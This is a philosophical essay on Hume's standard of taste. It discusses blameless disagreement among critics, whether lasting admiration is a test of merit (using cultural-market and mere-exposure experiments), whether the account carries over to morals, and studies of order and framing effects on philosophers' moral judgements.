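Commentators dispute whether true judges can disagree in these ways. In 1995 the British philosopher Malcolm Budd criticized Hume's "blithe optimism" that they would respond alike. Budd saw no reason why two people who meet Hume's conditions should feel the same about the same work. James Shelley replied in *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges* (2013) that true judges never disagree. If a critic seems to have all five qualities and still dissents, Shelley would ask whether her feelings are less responsive to beauty than the other judges' are, where beauty is whatever pleases most people of sound taste.

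The 2016 blog post *Hume's standard of taste* largely supports Shelley's view but raises a difficulty. Most good film critics admire *Citizen Kane*, but an extremely good critic might think it overblown kitsch. She will have seen it several times, so we can't assume that she was merely in a bad mood.

Shelley's answer to this critic has an awkward consequence. If her dissent is enough to show that she isn't a true judge, then the five qualities no longer determine who the true judges are. True judges will always be unanimous, but only because we remove anyone who disagrees. If we need separate evidence of a defect, we may find none, and then either two true judges disagree or she has a defect nobody can identify.

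According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shelley and Timothy Costelloe take the true judges to be perfect evaluators who never differ, while others, including Jeffrey Wieand and Mary Mothersill, emphasise passages in which even the best critics disagree. Hume's wording favours the second group. He wrote that where a difference between people is "entirely blameless on both sides", some "diversity in judgment is unavoidable", and we look in vain for a standard to reconcile their views (ST 28).

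### Ovid at twenty, Tacitus at fifty

Hume named two sources of blameless variation, people's different temperaments and the customs of their age and country (ST 28). A young man with warm passions will be more touched by love poetry than an older man who enjoys reflecting on how to live. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and "perhaps Tacitus at fifty" (ST 29). Ovid wrote about love, Horace recommended moderation, and Tacitus described life under tyrants. Hume thought that we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because he resembles us. Among people of the same age, some prefer simplicity and others ornament, and one reader will forgive twenty absurdities for a single moving line (ST 30).

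Comedy illustrates the effect of custom. In Terence's *Andria* and Machiavelli's *Clizia*, the plot centers on a young woman who never appears on stage, because respectable women in those societies stayed out of sight. Hume said that an English or French audience didn't enjoy this (ST 31). A learned reader can allow for the difference in manners, but ordinary spectators can't put aside their usual ideas. Hume didn't count the strangeness as a fault in the play, but he was stricter about works that present vicious conduct without condemning it.

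It isn't obvious how far the disagreement about Ovid goes. According to the blog post, Shelley takes Hume to mean that the young man and the old man both judge Ovid to be good, but the young man is more moved. The post objects that Hume doesn't say this. He doesn't in the paragraph about Ovid, but the next paragraph supports Shelley, because Hume writes there that a critic plainly makes an error if he approves of only one kind of writing and condemns all the rest (ST 30). Hume had also said that blameless variation produces a difference in the "degrees" of our approval or blame, but isn't enough to confuse beauty with deformity (ST 28). So a fifty-year-old may blamelessly prefer Tacitus, but he can't blamelessly call Ovid worthless.

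This suggests that the joint verdict might instead consist only of the comparisons on which all the true judges agree, with the others left open. After their discussion, Margaret, Duncan and Isobel all rank the ode above the other two poems, but they still disagree about whether the elegy is better than the satire. Their joint verdict would be that the ode is best, with no ranking of the other two. Similarly, true judges of every age could agree that Ovid, Horace and Tacitus are all far better than Ogilby, without agreeing on an order among the three.

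*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that the joint verdict is the standard because the judges' verdicts encompass blameless differences, not because they converge. This view is attractive partly because it gives us a reason to want variety on a panel, since three fifty-year-olds might agree completely and undervalue love poetry. But Hume wanted a standard to confirm one feeling and condemn another, and a set of differing verdicts can't do that by itself. The verdicts can do so only where judges who differ in age and temperament agree.

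### Looking for a defect first

Hume said that when people disagree about a work, we can usually find some defect, such as prejudice or lack of practice (ST 28). This implies that we should look for a defect on each side, and accept the difference as blameless only if we find none.

The committee would investigate Isobel's mark of 2 for the elegy. They would first check that all three had read the same version, then ask whether she knew and disliked the poet and whether she had read enough elegies to judge one. They would also ask about the circumstances in which she read it. Suppose her brother had died a month earlier and she could hardly bear to finish the poem. That isn't her fault, but it is a reason to ask her again later. Six months later, she gives it 5. When the others ask what still displeases her, she says the poem is too ornate, and they reply that they enjoy the ornament. They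 have now all noticed the same features of the poem. If nobody can find anything else wrong with any of the judges, they should accept the remaining difference between 5 and 8.

The search should cover both sides. Margaret and Duncan may agree because the same schoolmaster taught them to admire ornate poetry. Differences between ages need the same care. A man of fifty has usually read more than a man of twenty, so their tastes may differ partly because of practice rather than temperament. To find out, we would have to compare the older man with a young one who knows Tacitus well and still prefers Ovid.

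Failing to find a defect doesn't prove that there isn't one. How many we find depends on how hard we look, so a committee in a hurry to finish will judge most disagreements blameless.

### Does "blameless" already assume a standard?

We can't call a difference blameless without knowing what would count as a fault. A young man's ardour changes how he responds to Ovid, just as a fever changes how wine tastes to him. Hume treated the fever as a defect and the ardour as innocent, so he needed a way to distinguish them.

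Hume gave two hints about which disagreements remain open. The propensities of each age are "natural to us" (ST 29), and preferences that suit our own temperament are "innocent and unavoidable" (ST 30). Neither hint is enough to identify them. Favouring a friend's poem is natural, but Hume counted it as prejudice. A colour-blind man can't avoid seeing colours as he does, but nobody treats his eyesight as the standard for colour.

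A better answer is that calling a disagreement blameless requires a standard for judges but not for poems. Two readers differ blamelessly if both have the five qualities, are in a fit state to judge, and still disagree. We can check this without knowing whether Ovid is better than Tacitus, so the argument isn't circular.

Hume's requirement that a critic be free from prejudice remains difficult to apply. He told the critic to forget himself, but he also said that we try in vain to "divest ourselves" of the propensities of our time of life (ST 29). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume has to decide which disagreements are blameless in order to separate them from prejudices that disqualify a critic. His remark about condemning other kinds of writing helps somewhat. A reader who says he likes Ovid best is only reporting a preference, and he can add that Tacitus is just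 as great. If he ranks every love poem above every history, his preference has become a prejudice. But many cases fall in between. For example, a young critic might give every love poem one mark more than his older colleagues do. He condemns nothing, yet over a hundred prizes his extra mark will affect who wins.

### Designers who disagree

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shared standards from differences of taste among working professionals. They asked 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge designs that AI systems had made for 93 briefs. The designs included advertisements, web pages and product videos. Four systems responded to each brief, and the evaluators didn't know which system had made which design. They chose between designs in pairs and gave their reasons, then scored each design from 1 to 5 on how faithfully it followed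 the brief, how usable it was and how visually appealing it was.

The evaluators agreed more about whether a design followed its brief than about its visual appeal. Both judgements require a trained eye, but an evaluator can check a design against the brief, much as Sancho's kinsmen could check their verdict against the key. Evaluators also tended to agree about obvious failures, such as illegible text. When the designs were competent, the evaluators' choices depended more on personal preference. One reviewer called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

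Agreement also changed with the stage of the work. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement among the judges' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). For advertising images it rose from 0.345 at the stage of first ideas to 0.549 at the stage of final corrections, when evaluators were judging checkable details such as lettering and contrast. For web pages it fell from 0.484 to 0.333. By the final stage all the pages worked acceptably, and evaluators increasingly explained their rankings by personal preference. This fits Hume's observation that people treat tastes as equal when the works are close in merit (ST 8).

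The study is small, as its authors acknowledge, and they work for Contra, the network of freelance professionals that supplied the evaluators. Their tables break agreement down by system, type of design and stage, but not by scale, so it is hard to tell from them how much more the evaluators agreed about the brief. Agreement was low in general. They report 60 values of Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Hodgson's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement. Only 8 of them reach 0.4, and 12 are below zero.

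Hopkins and colleagues interpret disagreement about visual appeal as a legitimate difference of taste. Hume would want them to look for defects first. An evaluator who gives a design 2 for appeal might give it 4 the following week, and a single score can't show whether she would. Many of Hodgson's wine judges gave the same wine different scores. The procedure also didn't have evaluators compare notes, so the reviewer who thought the advertisement looked cheap never heard what the other reviewer admired in it. To find out whether their difference is blameless, someone would have to show each of them what the other saw and then ask them both again.

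## Does lasting admiration across ages and nations show that a judgement is right?

Asking the two reviewers again a week later would show whether their first opinions were passing ones. Hume thought that the opinions of later generations test poems in a similar way, over a much longer time. His example was Homer, who pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and was "still admired at Paris and at London" (ST 11).

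Hume argued that a bad poet can be popular for a while because someone powerful praises him or because readers share his prejudices, and that envious rivals may hold back a good one. Readers born centuries later, or in another country, don't have these pressures, so a poem that still pleases them must do so by its own qualities. Since the least disturbance can upset a single reading, we learn more from the "durable admiration" of works that have outlived fashion than from the effect of one beauty on one occasion (ST 10).

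Hume thought admiration for poets lasts longer than admiration for philosophers. Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes "may successively yield to each other", he wrote, while readers continue to admire Terence and Virgil (ST 26). He held that a civilised nation can easily choose the wrong philosopher to admire, but is never wrong for long about its favourite epic or tragic poet (ST 27). This is a bold claim for an essay about whether taste has any standard, because it makes feeling a steadier guide than reasoning.

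The comparison between philosophy and poetry makes poetry look better than it should. Nobody can believe both Aristotle and Descartes about why a stone falls, so one theory loses followers as the other gains them, but a reader can enjoy both Virgil and Milton. Poems may also outlast philosophical systems partly because, unlike those systems, they can't be refuted.

### A second standard, or evidence about the judges?

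Hume called the joint verdict of the true judges the standard of taste, and his wording suggests that he meant lasting admiration as evidence rather than as a rival standard. He wrote that the best way of "ascertaining" whether someone has delicacy is to appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed on (ST 17). Lasting works can therefore be used to test critics, and if a critic is bored by all of them, we have reason to doubt that critic's delicacy. We still need critics to judge new works, which haven't had time to earn lasting admiration.

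However, the two kinds of evidence are not independent. If critics made Homer famous, testing a new critic on Homer partly tests whether she agrees with earlier critics.

The verdict of a true judge can also conflict with lasting admiration, as Hume's low opinion of Bunyan shows. Hume had a better claim than most to be a true judge, but people in many countries still read *The Pilgrim's Progress*, while few outside universities read Addison, whom he preferred. If lasting admiration is evidence, it suggests that Hume was wrong, and he may have let his dislike of Bunyan's religion affect his judgement of the prose.

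### Why works survive

Works survive for reasons other than pleasing people. Before printing, a play lasted only if someone paid to have it copied, and schoolmasters decided much of what scribes copied. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, and seven survive complete. Of Euripides's surviving plays, ten seem to come from a selection made for readers and schools. Another nine survive because part of an alphabetical edition of his works happened to escape destruction, and they include *Ion* and *Electra*, which critics now value highly. So the schoolmasters passed over good plays, and many of the lost ones were probably good too.

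Schooling also weakens Hume's point about Paris and London. Educated people in both cities had learned Latin from the same few authors, under teachers who told them whom to admire, so their judgements were hardly independent. Admiration from readers with no classical schooling would be much better evidence of Homer's merit.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Hume could observe only one history, so he couldn't see whether other poets might have become famous if early readers had chosen differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories at once. They set up a website with 48 songs by bands the participants didn't know. In two experiments, 14,341 people, most recruited through a website for teenagers, listened to songs, rated them and downloaded any they wanted.

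A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded song was at the top. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who couldn't see the download counts.

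In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the independent choosers. The hits also differed more between worlds than chance differences between groups could explain. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the ranking was more conspicuous. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that "any other result was possible".

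Homer's fame is good evidence that he isn't a bad poet, but weaker evidence that he is better than a forgotten rival of nearly equal merit. The first point is close to what Hume needed to rank Milton above Ogilby.

Neither experiment lasted three months, though, and Hume's claim was about what happens after early influences have faded. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, looked for this fading in the same data. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking by quality. The later half matched better in all eight worlds of the first experiment and in seven of the eight in the second. In one world the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.74, close to the 0.79 reached by a sample of independent choosers of about the same size, so most of the early distortion had gone.

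*Leading the Herd astray* (2008), by Salganik and Watts, describes a harsher experiment, with 12,207 participants, that supports the same conclusion. They inverted the popularity chart, so that visitors saw the most downloaded song with the count of the least downloaded, and so on through the list. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, because people downloaded what they thought others liked. But van de Rijt examined the pairs in which a worse song had swapped places with a better one and found that the better song had always begun to catch up. In one world, later visitors downloaded the best song 99 times and the worst 58 times, although the best had started at the bottom of the list.

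### How much readers must judge for themselves

Van de Rijt uses a simple example to explain the correction and show when to expect it. In it, only 15 percent of readers would prefer the worse of two poems on their own, but 95 percent of the first generation chose it because a king liked it. Later readers know what share of all earlier readers chose it, and they compromise between that share and their own taste. The table extends his example over twenty generations, first with readers who give their own taste half the weight, as in his version, and then with readers who give it only a tenth.

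| Generation after the first | Choose the worse poem (own taste counts for half) | Choose the worse poem (own taste counts for a tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 87% |
| 2 | 45% | 83% |
| 20 | 25% | 70% |

When readers give their own taste half the weight, the better poem is ahead by the second generation, but when they give it a tenth, the king's favourite is still far ahead after some five hundred years. How quickly a false reputation fades depends on how much readers respond to the work itself, so teaching pupils what to admire before they have read it can preserve a mistake for centuries.

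Van de Rijt also limits his argument to cases where people can still get hold of the less popular choice, so it doesn't apply to a play that has been lost. "Quality" in these experiments means what most of the same audience would have chosen unprompted. The teenagers' charts were therefore moving towards the teenagers' own taste, which Hume would not have accepted as a standard.

### Do people admire what they have seen most often?

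A long reputation might also create the admiration that seems to justify it. People tend to like things more when they have come across them before, even if they don't remember it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and the American psychologist James Cutting suspected that it helps keep famous paintings famous. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, he showed his undergraduates Impressionist paintings for two seconds at a time over a course of lectures. His 2003 paper used 66 images, Big Think reports. Exposure to lesser-known paintings made students like them more. Cutting also found that adults tended to prefer the pictures that had been reproduced more often, while children showed no such preference.

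If this explains Homer's reputation, then centuries of admiration show only that people kept exposing their children to Homer. The result with children is weaker evidence against Hume than it seems, because children have had little exposure to famous pictures and little practice in judging any. Both increase with age, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them changes people's preferences.

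Aaron Meskin and colleagues raised a different objection in "Mere Exposure to Bad Art" (2013). Cutting's paintings were all good, so repeated viewing might have helped the students notice their merits. Meskin's group used landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American who sold sentimental scenes under the trademark "Painter of Light". They showed students some pictures more often than others and asked how much they liked each one. According to Big Think, the students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing more of them.

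We would expect this from Hume's remark about showy writing, and it counts against the idea that a canon could keep just any work admired through repetition. But the researchers decided beforehand that Kinkade was the bad painter, and one painter is a small sample. Repetition can also spoil good things, such as a favourite song. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to run the experiment with many painters whom independent judges had already ranked.

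### The long approval of slavery

Slavery seems to pass Hume's test of lasting approval better than most poems do. Greeks, Romans and many other peoples kept slaves for thousands of years, and most of the ancient authors who mention the practice accept it. Large-scale organised opposition is less than three centuries old. If long acceptance showed that a judgement was right, we would have more reason to approve of slavery than of abolition.

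But Hume gave weight to time because it removes the influence of interest, envy and authority, and it did not remove interest from judgements about slavery. A Roman who admired Homer gained nothing from Homer's reputation, but one who approved of slavery in Athens probably lived off slaves himself. He then had a stake in the practice, even though he had none in the Athenians' slaves. The agreement of many slave-owning nations is therefore much weaker evidence than the agreement of many disinterested readers.

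The approval was never general either. Grigoriev (2020) remarks in *History Will Judge* that what pleases slave-owners is unlikely to win the approval of the slaves. Slaves left very few writings, so the surviving books make agreement look wider than it was. Terence, one of Hume's own examples of lasting fame, came to Rome as a slave, according to his ancient biographer, and wrote his plays after his master had educated and freed him, a chance few other slaves had.

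A defender of slavery could reply that Hume attributes approval of slavery to self-interest only because he already thinks slavery wrong. Hume can avoid this objection by examining both sides in the same way. He could ask whether people who gained from slavery approved of it more than people who didn't, whether free men changed their minds after pirates captured and sold them, and whether the opponents of slavery had something to gain. Someone with no opinion about slavery could investigate all of this, and could also check whether either side's view rested on ignorance. Aristotle defended slavery partly on the ground that some people are slaves by nature, because they can't deliberate for themselves. That is a claim about what people can do, and every freed slave who ran a business was evidence against it.

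Hume's record shows how hard it is to be a good judge. He condemned ancient slavery in his essay "Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations", partly because it made the masters cruel. Yet in a footnote to "Of National Characters" he wrote that he suspected black people of being naturally inferior to white people. He could have discovered his mistake through the kind of inquiry he recommended to critics.

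A fair inquiry may show that interest and ignorance produced the approval of slavery. That would remove the evidence in favour of slavery but wouldn't yet show that slavery is wrong, just as finding that flatterers praised a poem doesn't show that the poem is bad. Some people may also approve of slavery without either influence. A citizen might own no slaves, gain nothing from them and believe nothing false about them, but care less about their misery than about the philosophy their owners have time to write. Hume could say only that this man's concern for others doesn't reach far enough. That is a moral criticism, and it relies on Hume's claim in the moral *Enquiry* that the feeling behind moral language must extend to all mankind. So he can explain away most of the approval of slavery without assuming that slavery is wrong, but not all of it.

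### When later generations judge better

Grigoriev doubts the common view that later generations are bound to judge a politician more clearly. Historians may read memos that were secret at the time, but contemporaries also knew things that no document records. Distance in time is a greater problem for a judge of character than for a critic, because anyone who learns Greek can still read Homer, but nobody can now meet Brutus. Moral opinion also does not steadily converge, because periods of agreement give way to periods of conflict. Hume thought that a civilised people could sink back into barbarism.

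The general point of view should help later generations judge, because they can leave out their own interests. But Grigoriev finds that it fits public figures badly. Hume wrote in his *History of England* that Elizabeth I would not have been very amiable as a private person, though he thought her a great ruler. The Stuart kings had many private virtues and ruled badly. A dictator may delight his family and friends, so sympathy with his narrow circle would mislead us. Grigoriev suggests that we should also judge the people affected. If a man inspired everyone around him, and they turn out to have been an extermination squad, their good opinion shouldn't count in his favour. This matches how people actually judge, but it means we need to know something about who is virtuous before we can use the general point of view, which was supposed to tell us that.

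Grigoriev suggests that we judge people of other ages by asking what their contemporaries thought of them, how good their society was, and how far they rose above its standards. Attila may have been excellent by the Huns' standards, but the Huns were cruel and he did little to rise above them. The Roman philosopher Seneca is harder to judge. He wrote to a friend that slaves are human beings and that masters should treat them kindly, which was more than many Romans would have said, but he went on owning slaves. Grigoriev's questions let us credit Seneca for the letter while still condemning Rome for slavery.

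To condemn Rome, we need a standard for judging whole societies. Grigoriev thinks it parochial to use our own society as the standard, since people who resemble us aren't necessarily better. He proposes to judge the past "in the light of the future that we can sensibly hope for". This hope has to be based on what has already happened. Hume's contemporaries could see that useful rules had led people to respect justice, that the rule of law had brought security and trade, and that prosperity had made manners gentler. They could hope for more of this without assuming it was bound to come. This hope directed their sympathy away from their present interests and gave them a standard for their own society as much as for Rome. So later generations judge better when they have learned from history and are willing to judge themselves by the same standard.

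But people form their hopes from the feelings they already have. A humane Roman might sensibly have hoped for a future in which every master was kind, condemned earlier ages as cruel by that standard, and never imagined a Rome without slaves. Grigoriev accepts that such hopes can be mistaken, but relies on the several moral outlooks within most cultures to check one another. In Rome, slaves could have supplied the strongest check, but the Romans who wrote about the city's future didn't consult them.

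## Does Hume's account of taste carry over to morals?

Hume described the true judge only for the arts, and he did not say that the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of virtue. He did encourage a comparison between the arts and morals by writing of "moral beauty" in both the *Treatise* and the moral *Enquiry*. Applying his claim that time tests the reputations of poets to moral opinions as well would treat judging slavery as the same sort of thing as judging Homer.

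### Why the two might work alike

Hume distinguished beauties that please at first sight from beauties that take some thought (EPM 1.9). Natural beauties mostly please at first sight, and if someone doesn't find a sunset beautiful, no argument will change that. In the fine arts, we often have to reason a good deal before we "feel the proper sentiment". Hume thought that moral beauty is largely like beauty in the fine arts. For example, someone who hears that a magistrate has jailed a weeping father may condemn the magistrate until learning what the father did.

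In the footnote to T 3.2.8.8, Hume raised the question of right and wrong taste about "morals, eloquence, or beauty" together, but put off answering it. Goodine (2012), in *Of The Standard of Sentiments*, suggests that the essay on taste contains much of what Hume would have put in his unwritten book on criticism, and so answers a question that the *Treatise* left open.

Goodine also argues that the comparison with beauty explains moral correction better than the comparison with eyesight. When he tells himself that a baseball pitcher's mound is round, it still looks oval from where he sits. But when he thinks about how much good a man's attentiveness does his family, he often comes to feel more warmly towards the man. Learning can also change our feelings. Hume thought that a well-ploughed field pleases us because we associate it with other people's pleasure. Goodine points out that an eighteenth-century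 Scot would probably get little pleasure from a well-kept slope of rice paddies, because he hadn't learned to connect them with anyone's pleasure. Walking closer wouldn't help him, but education would, just as practice helps a critic. This is an advantage of the comparison with beauty, though Hume admitted that some moral feelings don't change however much we reflect.

According to Chamberlain, Don Garrett and Sayre-McCord both treat Hume's standard of morals as closely analogous to his standard of taste. Chamberlain disagrees. He thinks approval follows automatically once we have classified a trait, in which case morality doesn't need specially qualified people whose feelings set the standard. Even on this reading, experience matters a great deal, much as practice does for a critic. Hume thought that "uncultivated nations" rank courage above justice and beneficence because they have not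 yet fully experienced the advantages of those two virtues (EPM 7.15).

### Must good moral judges be rare?

Hume called the true judge of the arts "so rare a character" even in the most polished ages (ST 23). He couldn't say the same of people who can take up the general point of view, because everyone who uses moral words is supposed to be able to do so. In the *Enquiry*, he based those words on a feeling that all people share, and wrote that "the humanity of one man is the humanity of every one" (EPM 9.6). People with no ear for sonnets can ignore them, but they still have to make moral judgments, because everybody has to decide whom to trust.

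The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because people share humanity only "in some degree". Almost anyone can see what is wrong with beating a child. Fewer people notice that a host's jokes are humiliating a woman among his guests, and those who miss it lack something like delicacy. If an observant guest quietly tells the others to look at the woman's face, most of them will see it. Hume similarly says that people who miss a fine line in a poem can feel it once someone points it out (ST 27).

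The observant guest is a kind of expert, but the others don't have to take her verdict on trust. Hume asked more of the bad critic, who must conclude that "the fault lies in himself" even if he still can't feel what others feel (ST 16). Asking this often in morals would be dangerous. For example, a town should suspect an official who wants it to condemn someone for a vice that only he can perceive.

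### Agreeing on the words

Hume noted near the start of the essay on taste that writers of all nations praise justice, humanity, prudence and truthfulness, and that people usually credit reason with this agreement about morals (ST 3). He accepted the explanation "so far as the unanimity is real", but thought some of the agreement comes from language. The word "virtue" implies praise, so nobody who understands it can use it to condemn.

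His example was Homer and François Fénelon, a French archbishop whose prose epic about Ulysses's son appeared in 1699. Both admire heroism and prudence, but Homer's Achilles is far more ferocious than Fénelon would allow, and his prudent Ulysses often lies when he has nothing to gain by it. In Fénelon's book, the son risks his life rather than lie.

So if a panel of judges all agree that kindness is a virtue, we have learned only that they speak the same language. Hollis's staff and the hungry villagers would both say it but disagree about Hollis. To find out whether judges share a standard, we have to ask them about particular people. Taste has the same problem with words such as "elegance". It also weakens Hume's argument in the *Treatise* that people need a common point of view to converse, because people can converse for years using the same moral words without noticing that they apply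 them differently.

Hume next used the Koran to make this point, and used it badly (ST 4). He argued that its praise of justice and charity proves little, since the Arabic words for these must be words of praise, and that we should look at which actions it commends. This method is sensible, but he called the book a "wild and absurd performance" and claimed that it praises treachery and cruelty when they benefit believers. He made none of the allowances that he required, later in the essay, of a critic reading a speech from another age or nation.

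### Homer's rough heroes

Hume wanted critics to accept foreign manners. Homer's princesses fetch water from the spring and his kings cook their own dinners, and Hume thought readers shocked by this show "false delicacy" (ST 31–32). He pointed out that we don't throw away portraits of our ancestors because of their ruffs. But he thought a poem is worse if it describes vicious conduct without condemning it. He found such sentiments even in Homer, and wrote, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into" them (ST 32). He likewise thought critics should overlook the absurdities of pagan theology, but not the bigotry of a French tragedy whose hero, a priest, warns his wife that the earth may swallow her for talking to a priest of Baal (ST 34–35).

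Mason (2001), in *Moral Prejudice and Aesthetic Deformity*, argues that Hume seems to face a dilemma. A critic has to be free from prejudice, which Mason takes to mean that he gives up his own prejudices and adopts those of the work's intended audience. If he does this with Homer, he has to set aside his moral convictions, and Hume thought that doing so would corrupt his feelings. If he refuses, he seems prejudiced, and so isn't a true judge.

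The problem is sharper because Hume was more tolerant in *A Dialogue*. As Mason reads that work, a modern moral judge can approve of the Greeks' rough valour because it was useful to a society so often at war, yet the same valour is a blemish to a critic. Mason explains that the moral judge only has to sympathise with other people's responses, while the critic has to share them. Someone who thinks ruffs ridiculous can easily be pleased that a portrait delighted the sitter's friends. It is much harder for him to find the ruffs splendid himself, which Mason thinks is what Hume asked of a critic. Doing the same with Homer would mean admiring Achilles's ferocity.

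Mason thinks that Hume escapes the dilemma by distinguishing the prejudices that a critic should adopt from those he should disown. This is the right solution, but the critic then needs to know which manners are vicious and which are only strange. Hume's answer is weak. He wrote that a man who is confident of "the rectitude of that moral standard" is right to guard it (ST 33), but the Parisians who applauded the priest were confident too. Hume also said that changing our moral feelings would take "a very violent effort". That effort can't justify refusing to change them, because earlier in the essay he told critics to do violence to their imaginations.

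A critic has a better reason if he can point to the harm that the conduct does, as Hume's moral theory recommends. His refusal to admire it then rests on evidence that doesn't depend on his upbringing. But a true judge of poetry must then already have a moral standard by which to recognise vice, so we can't define that standard as whatever true judges approve.

### People on the receiving end

Goodine quotes Korsgaard's remark that when we choose daylight as the standard for colours, we decide only how it is best to talk. In morals and taste, Korsgaard thinks, we also decide "who is entitled to our love and services" and what we should try to be like. Morals seem to go further than taste in this respect, since a person can lose a job or a friend over a moral verdict. A critic's verdict does not harm the poem, although it may harm the poem's author.

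This changes what we should do about blameless variation. Two critics who differ blamelessly about Ovid can each keep their own preference. But a parish deciding whether to dismiss a schoolmaster for harshness has to choose, even if its best judges still disagree after a fair inquiry. It might dismiss him only if nearly all of them favour it, because a wrongful dismissal would ruin him. Or it might worry more about the pupils and dismiss him on a bare majority. Either choice depends on how much each mistake would hurt somebody, which Hume doesn't discuss in his essay on taste.

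Unlike statues, people can also give evidence about themselves. The schoolmaster can explain why he punished a boy, and the boy can say what it was like. So a moral judge who attends only to "the very object which is submitted to his examination", as Hume told critics to do (ST 21), has to listen to the people involved as well as observe them.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that Hume's theory was unfit for such serious matters. If a judge in court only has to feel after learning the facts, Reid wrote, "he ought to be called a feeler". Hume could reply that judges in court apply settled rules, which he explained by their benefits to society, not by the judge's feelings about each case. Reid's complaint is stronger when there are no such rules, as with the schoolmaster's harshness.

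### Nothing at the bottom of the cask

The key settled what was in the wine that Sancho's kinsmen tasted. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, whom Goodine also quotes, objected that Hume's theory gives us no comparable way to settle a moral disagreement. She argued that if moral claims were objective, we could show that one party was mistaken, as a voyage round the globe refutes someone who thinks the earth is flat.

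But taste is not much better off, since the key didn't show whether the wine was good. Morals often have evidence of the same kind. If a housekeeper suspects that the steward is cheating and everybody laughs at her, the account books may prove her right. In one way, morals are easier to judge. Hume held that a virtue is useful or agreeable to somebody, and we can often find out whether a trait is useful. He gave no such short list of what makes a poem good. This is why people could overturn a moral verdict on luxury once they had learned more about its effects.

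Evidence about effects cannot settle a dispute between people who agree on all the facts. Goodine imagines someone who knows everything an unprejudiced person knows but simply prefers the pleasure of one ethnic group to that of another. We have no further evidence to show him. Hume could say that prejudice disqualifies him as a judge, but then we need a way to detect prejudice without relying on our own verdict.

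One way to test a moral judge is to check whether he contradicts himself, as Hodgson checked wine judges. But this can only rule people out, because a thoroughly consistent racist would pass.

### Do trained moral judges contradict themselves?

Professional philosophers are the obvious people to test, since they have more practice than most at thinking about difficult moral cases. When experiments showed that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's moral judgements, some philosophers replied that nobody had shown this about experts. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this reply the "expertise defense".

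In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave people pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order changed philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. It also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. After seeing the cases in one order, 62 percent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent after the other order.

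Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a good chance to do better. In it, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects judged versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five by pushing a hiker into its path. Some participants saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, you pull a lever that drops someone into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

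| | Switch comes first | Switch comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch, all participants | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Ethics specialists who rated Switch and the other case the same | 26% | 56% |

On average, people who saw Switch first thought diverting the boxcar slightly good, and people who saw it second thought it slightly bad. Philosophers' judgments were no more stable than other people's. The shift looked larger among professors who specialised in ethics than among the other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

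Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect on arguments for and against, consider other versions of each case, and wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much.

The second experiment in the study tested the effect of wording. In the scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. When the description gave the numbers who would be saved, 32 percent of philosophers and 43 percent of other participants chose the gamble. When it gave the numbers who would die, 79 percent of philosophers and 83 percent of the others did. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on such framing effects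 did no better than the rest.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the change may be reasonable, because people might take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second case people saw as much as the first, but its effect was weaker. They also think experts would know the numbers were meant to be exact. The finding about principles is less secure, because in the second study the order of the cases made no clear difference to how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect.

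Hume might not have found the order effects surprising, since he thought that we learn how much praise a thing deserves by comparing it with others. Someone who has just considered pushing a man to his death will judge the switch case differently. But the result then depends on which case comes first. Hume's advice to look at a work more than once and "in different lights" (ST 19) suggests considering the cases in both orders before deciding. A panel can get a similar result if half of its members see each order. The average rating of Switch would then be (3.2 + 4.2)/2 = 3.7. But averaging won't help if everyone on the panel reads the same misleading description, because it will bias them all in the same direction.

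The studies don't rule out good moral judges, because the cases were brief and imaginary and philosophers' training is mostly in argument. A nurse or a magistrate with long experience of people in trouble might be closer to Hume's idea of a practised judge, and the studies didn't single out such people. Still, people who had studied these very cases did no better, which counts against practice as a safeguard.

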